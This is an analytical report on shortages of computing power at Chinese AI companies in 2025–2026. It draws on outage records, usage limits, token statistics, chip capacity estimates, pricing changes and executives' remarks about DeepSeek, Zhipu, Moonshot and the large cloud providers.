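DeepSeek cut its night-time prices in February 2025 without raising daytime ones. In August 2026, it introduced peak-hour rates to move some use to evenings and weekends, according to the technology blog Chaping's *没收过钱的DeepSeek，限个流就成罪人了？* (2026). It also planned to raise its API prices, according to a headline of 6 August listed in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek网页及API部分中断* (2026).

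Demand was growing quickly by then, and the best public record of it is from OpenRouter. The table combines weekly figures from the news magazine 中国新闻周刊's report on the outages, *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026); Yicai's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026); and 大G看科技's *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (2026).

| Week in 2026 | DeepSeek's most-used model | Tokens on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July to 2 August | V4-Flash | 7.2 trillion |
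| From 14 September | V4.1-Flash | 15.8 trillion |
| 19 to 25 October | V4.1-Flash | 33.6 trillion |
| 9 to 15 November | V4.1-Flash | 59.2 trillion |
| Late November | V4.1-Flash | 100 trillion |

Use doubled every four to five weeks. 中国新闻周刊 reports an 801% jump in the October week alone, but this is probably an artefact. The new version of DeepSeek's model has 1017 in its name, which suggests it was released on 17 October, so the previous week's count would have covered only a day or two.

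DeepSeek had months of warning that this demand was growing, which it lacked in January 2025. But use on OpenRouter grew eightfold in the 15 weeks to mid-November, and few companies could install chips that fast. Better software can make up some of the shortfall, as it did for V4.

Most of the growth came from heavier use. Agents account for 80% of tokens, according to OpenRouter data cited by the 21st Century Business Herald. The newspaper also reports that WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, had 32 million monthly users in September, more than seven times as many as a quarter earlier. WorkBuddy's token use grew fiftyfold between its launch in March and the end of October.

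WorkBuddy also shows a drawback of open weights, which is that DeepSeek can get some of other hosts' peak demand on top of its own. Cloud companies run their own copies of DeepSeek's models for such products, and these copies handle the steady part of the load. According to the newspaper, when the copies are full, the companies often send the remaining requests to DeepSeek's API. The newspaper points out that WorkBuddy failed during several of DeepSeek's outages, which would be hard to explain if Tencent served it entirely from its own copies.

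### What the outages show

DeepSeek's status page lists ten failures between 2 October and 15 November, according to 南方都市报's *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026). Most lasted minutes or tens of minutes, and some affected only the search tool. The 21st Century Business Herald, which includes every period of slow service, counts 57 incidents since January. Incidents in the first half of the year were mostly slow or interrupted answers, and complete failures became more common from October.

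The longest of these failures was on 15 October, when the chatbot, the API and services that relied on them, such as WorkBuddy, were down from 8:11 to 13:04. DeepSeek gave API customers credit equal to what they had spent between 8 and 14 October and promised to prevent it from happening again.

The timing of this outage suggests that a lack of computing power did not cause it, although Yicai mentions industry speculation that it did. DeepSeek's service failed just after the quietest hours that Li and colleagues found, and it recovered two hours before the usual afternoon peak. A shortage of machines should cause failure near the peak and recovery as demand falls. An academic at Tongji University told 中国新闻周刊 that failures under heavy load can involve how a company directs traffic, isolates its systems from each other, keeps spare machines or recovers from faults. Problems with any of these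 could have turned a small fault into a five-hour outage.

Overload is more plausible for the outages that began at 16:58 on 3 November and 15:11 on 7 November. However, 7 November was a Saturday, and DeepSeek sets its prices on the assumption that demand is lower on Saturdays.

The outages also took up little time overall. From August to October, the V4.1-Flash API was available 99.46% of the time and the V4-Pro API 99.74%. 中国新闻周刊 converts the lower figure into 47 hours of downtime a year, or about 12 hours over the three months. This is weak evidence of a lasting shortage, though it is inconvenient for businesses that depend on the API. The limits on free users are better evidence, because DeepSeek imposed them deliberately and gave a reason.

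### The November limits

From 15 November, free users ran into several limits that DeepSeek had not announced. In one notice quoted by Caixin, DeepSeek told users that "due to insufficient computing power" it no longer supported long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours. Some users had seven days instead. In a second notice, also quoted by Caixin, DeepSeek gave the same reason for reading only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file.

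DeepSeek also capped single messages at about 40,000 characters and set a daily quota. Some people reached the quota in under two hours and saw the notice "due to busy servers, your daily usage limit has been reached", as translated in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026).

DeepSeek probably restricts inactive conversations because it deletes their cache. According to *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (卜, 2026), it keeps the cache of chatbot conversations for seven days and that of agents for three, the same periods as in the notices. After DeepSeek deletes the cache, its chips have to process the whole conversation again to generate a reply.

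DeepSeek's API prices give an idea of how much computing the cache saves. 大G看科技 reports that a million input tokens cost 0.02 yuan if they are in the cache and 1 yuan if they are not. For a new message in a conversation of 200,000 tokens, the history would therefore cost 0.004 yuan while it is cached and 0.20 yuan, 50 times as much, once it is not. Chaping, which also counts the work of generating the answer, estimates that reviving a conversation of that length just to say hello puts as much load on the servers as 15 to 40 or more normal rounds.

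Idle conversations probably don't occupy scarce chip memory, although 南方都市报 cites this as an alternative explanation. 卜 reports that DeepSeek keeps its long-term cache in a separate storage system of about 100 million gigabytes, so an idle conversation takes up space there and not on the AI chips.

DeepSeek's limits on old conversations, long messages and long files all reduce the amount of text its chips have to process from scratch, so the shortage was probably not just a pretext. A company that only wanted to annoy people into paying could have limited the number of messages without restricting old conversations. But the limits would also suit a company that had enough chips and wanted to use fewer of them for free users.

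### Who had to do without

The November limits did not apply to the API. Anyone could still buy credit and use as many tokens as they could pay for, within the usual cap on simultaneous requests. In February 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek stopped selling API credit but kept the chatbot open to everyone.

On 13 November, two days before the limits appeared, DeepSeek opened the app's web search, file reading and voice functions to API customers and published the code for a chat program, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开始限额了，这里是一份最全“搬家”手册* (2026). A free user who hit the quota could therefore install this program and continue by paying per token. DeepSeek's machines would do much the same work as before. So the company still had capacity for paying customers, whom it put first, but too little to serve everyone for free.

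Many users wanted to pay but found the API too complicated, and some asked for a monthly subscription, which DeepSeek did not sell. The company may have cared little about consumer revenue, which fits what Liang Wenfeng told investors. A more practical reason, according to Chaping, is that the heaviest subscribers would cost more than their flat fee, so DeepSeek would have to ration them too. Selling subscriptions during a shortage would also have created new obligations. A developer had earlier found quota-management code on DeepSeek's website that referred to a "coding plan", so the company may have been preparing a subscription anyway.

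A person in the industry told Yicai Global that DeepSeek might have to choose between training models, running its paid API and running its free chatbot. The November limits show that DeepSeek gave the chatbot the lowest priority, but not whether it also took chips away from research.

DeepSeek could probably also have served more users in late 2026 by answering more slowly, as it did in early 2025, when it used very large batches. In December 2026 its Huawei machines generated 138 tokens per second, more than six times as fast as in early 2025, and usually began an answer within about 0.3 seconds, according to *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026). Some of the gain comes from a lighter model and better software. But by November DeepSeek evidently preferred to serve some users well rather than all users poorly, perhaps because agents work in many rounds and each delay adds up.

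### New chips, same limits

The limits were still in force on 23 November, according to 霞光AI实验室's *免费AI的好日子，到头了？* (2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips and said the system was already handling large-scale user traffic, as Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports.

At least some of the machines DeepSeek had been waiting for in April were therefore in use, but free users had less access than in the spring. Demand may have grown faster than capacity, or DeepSeek may have used the new machines to serve paying customers. The supply of Huawei chips may also have been smaller than DeepSeek had hoped.

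Software may have delayed the benefit. DeepSeek published its basic Ascend components only in September and was still improving them at the end of November. This casts some doubt on Huawei's claim in April that everything was ready, though a system can run a model long before it can do so efficiently.

The new chips are also slower. DeepSeek reported that an Ascend chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, against 318.1 yuan for a competing chip, which 赵 thinks is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. DeepSeek would therefore need about 27 Ascend chips to replace ten of the competing chips. 大G看科技 warns that the measurements cover only two hours, one model and one type of machine. But they are close to Cunningham's earlier estimate that a slightly newer Nvidia chip can handle about three times the serving work of this kind of Ascend.

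### How much traffic the Huawei chips could carry

Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips. In July, Cunningham estimated that these could realistically serve 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the traffic went to V4-Flash. OpenRouter's 59.2 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November average about 8.5 trillion a day, so on these numbers DeepSeek should have had capacity to spare.

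| | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| Estimated capacity of 16,000 Ascend chips, mostly V4-Flash | 11 to 17 |
| Estimated capacity of the same chips, V4-Pro only | 3.1 to 4.8 |
| Estimated demand in July, API and business customers | 3 to 10 |
| DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter in July | 1.1 |
| V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter, 9 to 15 November | 8.5 |
| V4.1-Flash on OpenRouter, late November | 14.3 |
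| One DeepSeek cluster in October | 155 |

The comparison could overstate or understate demand on DeepSeek. OpenRouter also sends requests for V4.1-Flash to other companies that host it, so part of the 8.5 trillion tokens never reached DeepSeek. But most of DeepSeek's customers don't come through OpenRouter. In July, OpenRouter carried between a tenth and a third of the API and business traffic that Cunningham estimated. If that share had stayed the same, total demand in mid-November would have been between 23 and 77 trillion tokens a day, well above his estimate of capacity.

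A bigger problem is that some tokens take much more computation than others. DeepSeek found that 97.2% of the input users send to V4.1-Flash is text the model has already processed. If the same is true of the traffic on OpenRouter, only about 0.24 trillion of the 8.5 trillion tokens a day were new. An Ascend chip can process 26,000 new input tokens per second, so about 105 chips running around the clock could handle all of them. Generating the answers would take more chips, but far fewer than 16,000.

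DeepSeek's own figures confirm that the July estimate is out of date. In October, DeepSeek announced that a single cluster was processing 155 trillion tokens of V4.1-Flash a day (刘, 2026, *一张卡每小时收入38美元！DeepSeek开源推理框架并披露账本*). That is at least nine times what Cunningham thought 16,000 Ascend chips could process, and more than 18 times OpenRouter's mid-November traffic.

DeepSeek did not disclose how many chips the cluster has, but its published speeds allow a rough estimate. 龙's *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* gives peak speeds per chip of 80,000 new input tokens or 16,000 output tokens per second. Real use reaches about 80% of that. If 1% of all tokens are output, as an investor cited by 龙 assumes, the cluster would need roughly 800 chips to read prompts and 1,400 to write answers. The total of about 2,200 is close to the number DeepSeek used at its peak in February 2025, when it processed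 only 0.8 trillion tokens a day.

The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because of the assumption about output, but a huge improvement is plausible. In February 2025 the cache covered only 56% of the input, and the chips were older. V4.1-Flash uses about 8 billion parameters per token for reading and 16 billion for writing, compared with 37 billion for V3, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*.

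The traffic on OpenRouter therefore can't have caused the November shortage by itself. The machines must have been busy with other work, such as direct API customers, Chinese products like WorkBuddy, the free chatbot, V4-Pro or research. Perhaps many of the 16,000 Ascend chips had not arrived or were not yet serving users. Nobody outside DeepSeek can calculate how large the shortage was without knowing how the company divided its chips.

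### Why money did not solve it

Low API prices are a poor explanation for the shortage. DeepSeek calculated that each chip in its October cluster brought in $38 an hour at off-peak prices. 腾讯科技 points out that this figure is theoretical, because DeepSeek multiplied all the tokens by its list prices and did not publish how many of them customers paid for. If customers paid for only a quarter, a chip would still earn $9.50 an hour, more than twice the top of the $2 to $4 range that 龙 gives for renting a top chip outside China. A company that could rent suitable chips at $4 an hour or less would therefore have a good commercial reason to do so.

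By November 2026, DeepSeek could also have paid for far more than a few thousand additional chips. Chaping cites reports that the company raised about 50 billion yuan in June and 105.5 billion in October, more than $20 billion in total. A lack of capital may have limited it in earlier years.

The remaining explanations are a lack of chips, a lack of time or a lack of interest in serving more people. Lack of interest fits the chatbot, which makes no money, but not the API, because DeepSeek introduced peak-hour prices for it and compensated customers after an outage. The US rule on overseas rental came four days after the limits began, so it can't have caused them unless suppliers acted early.

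DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to a September Bloomberg report cited by Chaping. This would be ten times the allocation that Liang reportedly described, but no part of it will be ready before late 2027. A project of that size takes time in any country, so the wait alone is not evidence of a chip shortage. Meanwhile, DeepSeek was turning away free users instead of renting more chips, even though it had plenty of money and its machines were very profitable, which is better evidence of a shortage.

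## Sales caps, paused subscriptions and queues at other Chinese developers

At least eight Chinese companies besides DeepSeek have reportedly limited the use of their AI services since 2024. The evidence is good for Zhipu and Moonshot, which announced their limits and gave reasons. The evidence is weaker for the large internet groups, though they matter more to the question of chips because they rent computing power to other companies through their clouds.

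### Queues in 2024

The first reports came before DeepSeek was famous and coding agents were common. Lim (2024), in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, relays an account by The Information. Kuaishou, a short-video and livestreaming company, limited how many people could try the test version of Kling, its text-to-video model, because it might run short of capacity. Moonshot warned users of its chatbot that it might not have enough computing power at peak hours. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance told corporate customers who wanted heavy use to wait in line.

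The limit on Kling doesn't prove much, since companies often restrict test versions for other reasons. The queues at the three internet groups are stronger evidence, because heavy corporate users are the customers a cloud company most wants, and it loses revenue by making them wait. However, the report relies on anonymous sources, and none of the five companies confirmed it. Moonshot's own engineers did describe the same shortage in the Mooncake paper that year.

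### Zhipu's coding plan

Zhipu sells a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan, which lets programmers use its models as coding assistants. The number of users rose quickly after Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in late December 2025. On 21 January 2026, it announced that it would cut daily sales of new subscriptions to 20% of their previous level, according to Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026). The cap took effect on 23 January, with a new batch released at 10 a.m. each day. Existing subscriptions still renewed automatically. Zhipu called the shortage temporary but did not say when the cap would end.

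The company explained that customers were getting slow answers, and errors for too many simultaneous requests, at peak times on weekday afternoons. Chinese traffic is generally busiest during those hours, so a shortage of machines is a more likely cause than a fault or an attack.

The cap could slow growth in load but could not reduce the existing load. Suppose a plan has 100,000 subscribers, already enough to strain the machines, and gains 5,000 a day. Without a cap, it has 250,000 after 30 days. With sales capped at 1,000 a day, it has 130,000, still 30% more than at the start.

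Three weeks later, on 12 February, Zhipu also released a larger model, GLM-5, and raised its prices the same day. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* reports that the new model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion for its predecessor, so each token takes about 25% more arithmetic. If all 130,000 subscribers in the example switched to the new model and used it as much as the old one, the load would be about 62% higher than when the cap began.

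GLM-5 has 744 billion total parameters, more than double the old model's 355 billion. At one byte per parameter, the old model fits in a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, but Zhipu would have needed at least two such servers to hold a single copy of GLM-5, unless it compressed the model further.

Zhipu raised the price of its coding plan by at least 30%, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). CnTechPost reports increases of 30% to 60% for the plan and 67% to 100% for the API. The API increase was much larger than the increase in computation per token, so Zhipu was probably also taking advantage of strong demand. Existing subscribers kept their old price, so the increase gave them no reason to use the service less. It could discourage new subscribers, but Zhipu was already limiting their numbers.

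### A public search for machines

The cap and the higher prices did not solve the problem. Traffic jumped within hours of GLM-5's release, and Zhipu's staff had to find more computing power quickly. The company expanded its clusters of Chinese chips several times, but users still faced queues, delays and stuttering answers. It then publicly invited chipmakers, owners of large computing centres and companies that serve models for others to become its "computing power partners".

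This is some of the best evidence of a chip shortage at any Chinese developer, because Zhipu had already added machines and was advertising for more. A company that could order enough from its usual suppliers would have little need to advertise.

Money may have been part of the problem too. CnTechPost reports that Zhipu earned 191 million yuan in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent 1.6 billion on research and development. It had just gone public in Hong Kong, so it had some money, but a partner that supplied its own machines would have saved it a large investment. If Zhipu also lost money on each subscriber, adding customers would have increased its losses.

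Zhipu also seems to have had engineering trouble, since it invited chipmakers to work with it on adapting GLM-5 to their chips and offered to open technical interfaces to them. The model ran on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads, three Chinese designers whose products need different software. Zhipu's engineers therefore had to repeat much of the optimisation for each type of chip, and presumably got less performance from each at first than they would have from a single familiar type.

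China had idle chips at the time. When Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper, asked experts about Zhipu's sales cap, Cheng Le of Zhejiang University said that some computing centres made little use of their chips. The newspaper also blamed incompatible interfaces, which make it hard to move work between centres. Zhipu could still have been short of suitable chips, because a small cluster of older chips in a provincial centre may be useless for a model with 744 billion parameters. But the idle chips weaken the argument that a queue at Zhipu shows a national lack of hardware.

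Zhipu refunded coding-plan customers on April 13, according to the AI-generated summary that accompanies Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). The summary doesn't include the number of customers or the reason for the refunds. Zhipu may have been unable to deliver what it had sold, but companies also give refunds when they change a plan's terms.

### From flat fees to credits

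Zhipu changed the plan itself on 30 July. Its *Plan Update Announcement* (2026) introduced credits for new subscriptions. According to the Chinese version, customers spend credits based on how many tokens they use. Heavy users therefore run out sooner. Existing subscribers kept their terms, so the change could only have a gradual effect.

The plan still used up a customer's allowance faster at peak hours, but from then on all of Saturday and Sunday counted as off-peak. Zhipu's customers evidently did most of their coding on working days. In September, the company also let subscribers use a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, between 23:00 and 09:00 without drawing on their allowance if they used its own programming tool, ZCode. Subscribers using other supported tools got a double allowance at night, according to 0dev's *Zhipu AI Offers Free Nighttime Usage of GLM-5.3-Flash Model*.

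Offering free use at night costs a company little if its machines would otherwise be idle. Zhipu's offer ran for less than three weeks and was partly a promotion for ZCode, but the company would not have made it if it had been short of chips around the clock. By September, Zhipu was probably short of chips only during the day. That is still a shortage, because a programmer who needs help at three in the afternoon can't easily wait until eleven at night.

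Zhipu doesn't seem to expect its shortage of computing power to end soon. Liu and Osawa, in *China’s AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, cite three people with direct knowledge who said the company was considering designing its own AI chip. They write that surging demand and US export controls were making computing power a bigger constraint. Designing a chip and getting it made normally takes years, so this would be an odd response to a shortage that Zhipu expected to last only a few months. Zhipu might also want its own chip to lower its costs, as large American companies do.

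### Moonshot's pause after Kimi K3

Moonshot ran short of computing power much faster. It released Kimi K3 on Friday 17 July 2026 and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions late on Sunday. *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Moonshot said that requests were approaching its existing cluster's capacity and that it would use all its available computing power for existing subscribers. It apologised to those who had been looking forward to the model and could not use it properly.

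So the company stopped selling before its service collapsed, but the service had already slowed down. Shen notes that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) that Moonshot clearly did not have enough chips for the surge, but that the main reason was probably that it had not foreseen how popular K3 would be. He also called the model "very demanding" to run. His explanation seems right for the first weekend, since hardly any company could install enough machines in two days.

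Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) also points to the model's low price. A higher launch price would have held down demand, and Moonshot could have cut the price as new machines arrived. DeepSeek took a similar approach with V4-Pro in April.

Moonshot promised to reopen sales in batches as it added capacity. Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* (2026) notes that the company gave no timetable, so it is unclear how long the pause lasted. The trouble continued after that weekend. In TechRadar's *I tried to test China’s newest ChatGPT rival but couldn’t get in*, published on 27 July, a journalist describes downloading the Kimi app but being unable to use it because too many other people were doing the same.

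Moonshot also decided to sell new subscribers its ordinary chatbot and Kimi Code, its coding service, separately. One membership had covered both. The change was meant to let Moonshot "match compute more precisely", in the English wording quoted by PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*.

Splitting the combined plan lets a company admit more subscribers without adding chips. As an invented example, suppose a coding customer uses as much computing power as 20 chat customers, and one in five subscribers to the combined plan uses the coding service. The average subscriber then uses as much as 4.8 chat customers, so a company with room for 1,000 more chat customers can sell only about 208 combined memberships. If it sells the chatbot separately, it can admit all 1,000 chat customers at once and add coding customers later.

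### Other companies' machines

Moonshot published K3's weights soon afterwards. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan describes this as a way to use computing capacity that others have paid for. By 27 July, seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter, according to Willison (2026). Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

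Some companies therefore had suitable machines available ten days after the launch. This counts against the idea that K3 was too big for anyone to serve quickly. It also suggests that Moonshot's API price covered the cost of the machines, unless the other providers were willing to lose money for a while to attract customers. The consumer subscriptions may have been less profitable.

If those machines were outside China, then companies that US rules did not restrict could get chips. In July, Moonshot could still legally rent American computing power overseas. Washington made that illegal four months later. But negotiating a rental would have taken time, and Moonshot had less money than the leading American developers. The number of providers is therefore evidence that more chips would have helped, but only weak evidence about why Moonshot didn't have them.

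In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which started unnecessary subagents, extra copies of itself that work on parts of a task. This poor engineering wasted computing power and used up subscribers' allowances. Moonshot soon gave them back 25% of their monthly quota, according to Radar Digital's *Kimi refunds 25% of quota after failures in K3.1 Pro* (2026). A company with a severe shortage would hesitate to give back a quarter of a month's use, so Moonshot was perhaps less short of computing power than in July. It may equally have had no choice, because its customers had already paid for that use.

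### The large internet groups and MiniMax

Caixin reported on 21 April 2026 that a severe shortage of computing power was forcing major Chinese developers and cloud providers to slow services, ration access and raise prices. The article attributes the shortage to both supply and demand, particularly demand from coding assistants.

The details for each company come from the article's AI-generated summary. It is right about Zhipu's sales cap, which other outlets reported independently, but that doesn't guarantee the rest. Its claims about the other companies, which lack similar confirmation, are as follows:

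- MiniMax's API was overloaded or suspended.
- Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential work in several departments during the Spring Festival, the Chinese New Year holiday in February. In April, Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, leaving a premium one that often sold out.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of Doubao during the same holiday to save chips and prevent failures. It also restricted access to Doubao repeatedly and set periodic quotas on its cloud services.
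- Tencent and Baidu set periodic quotas for heavy users of their clouds.

Even if all of this is accurate, some of it is weak evidence of a shortage. Cloud companies everywhere limit heavy users, so a quota suggests a shortage only if it is new or stricter than before. The summary is also ambiguous about Alibaba's holiday measures. It says in one place that the company freed up computing power for its AI models, and in another that it wanted to prioritise training them. If the second version is right, Alibaba was reserving computing power for research rather than for its users.

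Alibaba struggled to meet demand for its coding package after encouraging that demand itself. Early in 2026, many Chinese users took up OpenClaw, an open-source agent nicknamed the lobster. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that this benefited Moonshot's API, which was good and cheap. According to a headline of 25 February listed in 每日经济新闻's *月之暗面Kimi称算力紧缺* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had slashed its token prices for people who ran "lobsters". If Alibaba stopped selling its cheapest coding package two months later, it had probably underestimated how much those customers would use.

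ByteDance had a cost problem, which can look like a chip shortage. In early May, according to two other headlines on the same page, it introduced paid tiers for Doubao at 68 to 500 yuan because computing for its 345 million monthly users had become too expensive. A company with enough chips may still not want to use them for people who pay nothing. But if ByteDance did switch off a feature over the holiday to save chips, cost alone is a poor explanation, since turning machines off for a week saves little money once a company has bought them.

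### Cloud price rises in March 2026

Alibaba and Baidu announced on the same day in March that they would raise prices for computing power on their clouds from 18 April. Alibaba's prices for its own AI chips rose by up to 34% and Baidu's computing prices rose by 5% to 30%, according to the blog post *China's AI Cloud Just Got 34% More Expensive* (2026). Both also raised the price of a type of file storage by 30%. The post has at least one mistake, the year of a DeepSeek release, but the price rises agree with Caixin's general account of clouds raising prices that spring.

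Price rises are useful evidence because they affect anyone who wants to rent chips, not just the users of one popular model. Alibaba says its chips are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H20. It could hardly have charged a third more for them if customers had been able to get plenty of better chips elsewhere. However, Baidu also blamed the higher cost of hardware, and according to the post, the big American clouds raised some AI prices in the same quarter. Part of the increase was therefore probably due to higher costs worldwide.

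Alibaba also said it was moving scarce computing power towards services that sell tokens. This could leave start-ups such as Moonshot, which depend on renting machines, unable to get enough chips even though there are many in China. Alibaba can either rent its chips to rivals or run its own Qwen models on them, and when chips are scarce it has a reason to put its own models first.

A price rise of 34% can also make it unprofitable to add machines. Suppose a company pays $2 per chip-hour and earns $2.30 from the tokens each chip produces in that hour. After the rise it pays $2.68, so it would lose 38 cents an hour on every chip it added. If it therefore added none, its customers would again see a shortage, even though the cloud company was willing to rent it the machines.

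### Manus and its American models

The Chinese start-up behind the agent Manus turned users away even though it did not depend mainly on Chinese computing power. When it launched Manus in March 2025, it admitted only people with invitation codes. Demand was so high that resellers offered the codes for thousands of dollars. The company apologised and said it had underestimated demand and had too little server capacity. It opened registration to everyone in May.

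Manus's agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude and partly on versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The Claude part in effect relied on Anthropic's computing power, which US restrictions on selling chips to China did not limit. Manus still had to pay for every call to the model, run a virtual computer for each task and stay within its suppliers' limits. A small company in any country could face these problems if it suddenly became famous. Manus's waiting list looked much like Moonshot's pause, so a paused service after a successful launch is weak evidence that export controls are causing a shortage.

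### Short surges and lasting shortages

The table sorts the cases by what triggered them and how the companies responded. "Quantity" means a company limited how much people could buy or use, and "price" means it charged more.

| Company and date | Trigger | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, 2024 | Interest in a test version | Quantity: fewer testers | Unknown |
| Moonshot, 2024 | Daily peaks | Warnings of insufficient capacity | Recurring |
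| Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, 2024 | Heavy corporate use | Quantity: queues | Unknown |
| Manus, March 2025 | Launch | Quantity: invitations only | About two months |
| Zhipu, January 2026 | Coding after a launch | Quantity: 80% fewer new subscriptions | At least three weeks; no end announced |
| Zhipu, February 2026 | Launch of a larger model | Price: plan up 30% to 60%, API up 67% to 100% | No end announced |
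| Alibaba and ByteDance, February 2026 (unconfirmed) | Holiday | Quantity: other work suspended, a feature switched off | The holiday |
| Alibaba and Baidu clouds, from April 2026 | General demand and hardware costs | Price: up by as much as 34% | No end announced |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax, by April 2026 (unconfirmed) | Mostly agents | Quantity: quotas, withdrawn plans, suspended APIs | Unknown |
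| Moonshot, July 2026 | Launch | Quantity: no new consumer subscriptions | No timetable for reopening |

The Manus case and the holiday measures are consistent with a short surge in demand. Moonshot's pause also began with a surge, but it was the company's second reported shortage in about two years. There were probably others, since Moonshot had repeatedly restricted access to Kimi by April 2026, according to Caixin's summary. A company that keeps running short after successful launches may be bad at forecasting demand, or it may have too little spare capacity to absorb even an ordinary surge, as one would expect if chips were hard to get.

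Zhipu's shortage outlasted its initial surge in demand. It started in January, continued after the company raised prices and added machines, and had not entirely gone by late summer, when peak-hour use still used up more of customers' allowances. GLM-5 and later models kept bringing in new demand, so this may have been a series of surges that Zhipu never quite caught up with rather than a single long shortage. The distinction matters for explaining the shortage, because a company that can buy chips freely should catch up eventually, unless demand grows faster than anyone can build data centres.

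The trouble in spring 2026 also affected many companies. Zhipu had problems from January, the two largest sellers of AI cloud computing raised prices in March, and by late April Caixin was describing a shortage across the industry. One company's popular launch can't explain that. Export controls could, because they affect all Chinese buyers at once, but so could agents, which reached many companies at about the same time. The timing fits agents better, because the shortage became more visible after Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 in January. Export controls may still explain why the companies had so little spare capacity when agents arrived.

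Most companies limited quantities first. Zhipu capped sales three weeks before it raised prices, and Moonshot stopped selling without announcing a price increase. They may have feared losing customers permanently to cheaper rivals. To the extent that they kept prices low for that reason, competition among Chinese developers worsened the shortages, in addition to any lack of chips.

### Publicity and resellers

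Scarcity can promote a product, and it helped make Manus famous. Selling a daily batch of subscriptions at ten in the morning resembles the way companies sell limited-edition shoes. Zhipu had gone public that month, and Wallstreetcn observed that the shortage confirmed strong demand. Moonshot's announcement that K3 had received "far more love than we expected" was also good publicity.

Marketing seems unlikely to have been the main reason, though. If Zhipu had machines to spare, it was giving up most of its new coding subscriptions when investors wanted growth. It also told the public that its service was slow and full of errors, which is bad publicity for a tool that programmers rely on. This argument is weaker if Zhipu lost money on every subscription, because turning customers away would then have cost it nothing. Even then, it would have limited sales because its price did not cover the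 computing, and publicity would have been an added benefit.

Resellers are a more plausible secondary reason. China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product* reports that Zhipu announced its sales cap together with a crackdown on "malicious" use. The report does not define "malicious", but flat-fee plans are known to be vulnerable to reselling. Suppose a subscription costs 100 yuan a month and allows use that would cost 1,000 yuan through the API. A reseller can buy the subscription, charge other people a total of 500 yuan to use the account, and keep 400. If an ordinary subscriber uses a third of the allowance and the reseller's customers use all of it, the resold account puts three times the load on the machines.

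A sales cap alone does little to stop resellers, who can write programs that buy the day's batch the moment it goes on sale, before ordinary customers can. Zhipu's February price rise may even have helped resellers, since accounts opened earlier kept the old price and became more valuable. Monitoring accounts for unusual use is a better remedy. So is charging by the token, provided that credits cost about as much as the same use of the API.

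## What Chinese AI leaders say about compute shortages

Leaders of Chinese AI companies have complained about a lack of computing power for years. Most of their remarks are about training models or running experiments, though journalists often use them to explain slow chatbots and capped subscriptions. The few remarks about serving users conflict. Alibaba and Tencent told shareholders that they could not meet all the demand from cloud customers, while DeepSeek's founder told investors that a lack of demand would limit his sales to businesses before a lack of computing power did.

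| Speaker | When and where | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek | July 2024, media interview | The ban on advanced chips was the problem, not money | Training and experiments |
| Martin Lau, president of Tencent | May 2025, earnings call | Tencent had enough advanced chips for several more generations of models | Training |
| Tencent executives | November 2025, earnings call | Tencent had enough chips for itself, but its cloud would have grown faster with more | Serving and renting to customers |
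| Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba | November 2025, earnings call | Alibaba could not install servers as fast as orders grew | Serving and renting to customers |
| Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen | January 2026, conference | Daily demand took up most of the computing power | Research, squeezed by serving |
| Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu | January 2026, same conference | The gap with the United States might be widening | Quality of models |
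| Liang Wenfeng | May 2026, private meeting, leaked in July | DeepSeek had too few chips to train much larger models | Training and experiments |
| Liang Wenfeng | Same meeting | Demand ultimately limits sales to businesses, not computing power | Serving |

### Liang's early interviews

Liang rarely speaks in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* mentions only two interviews, in 2023 and 2024, both with the Chinese outlet Waves. Journalists have therefore reused the same few remarks many times.

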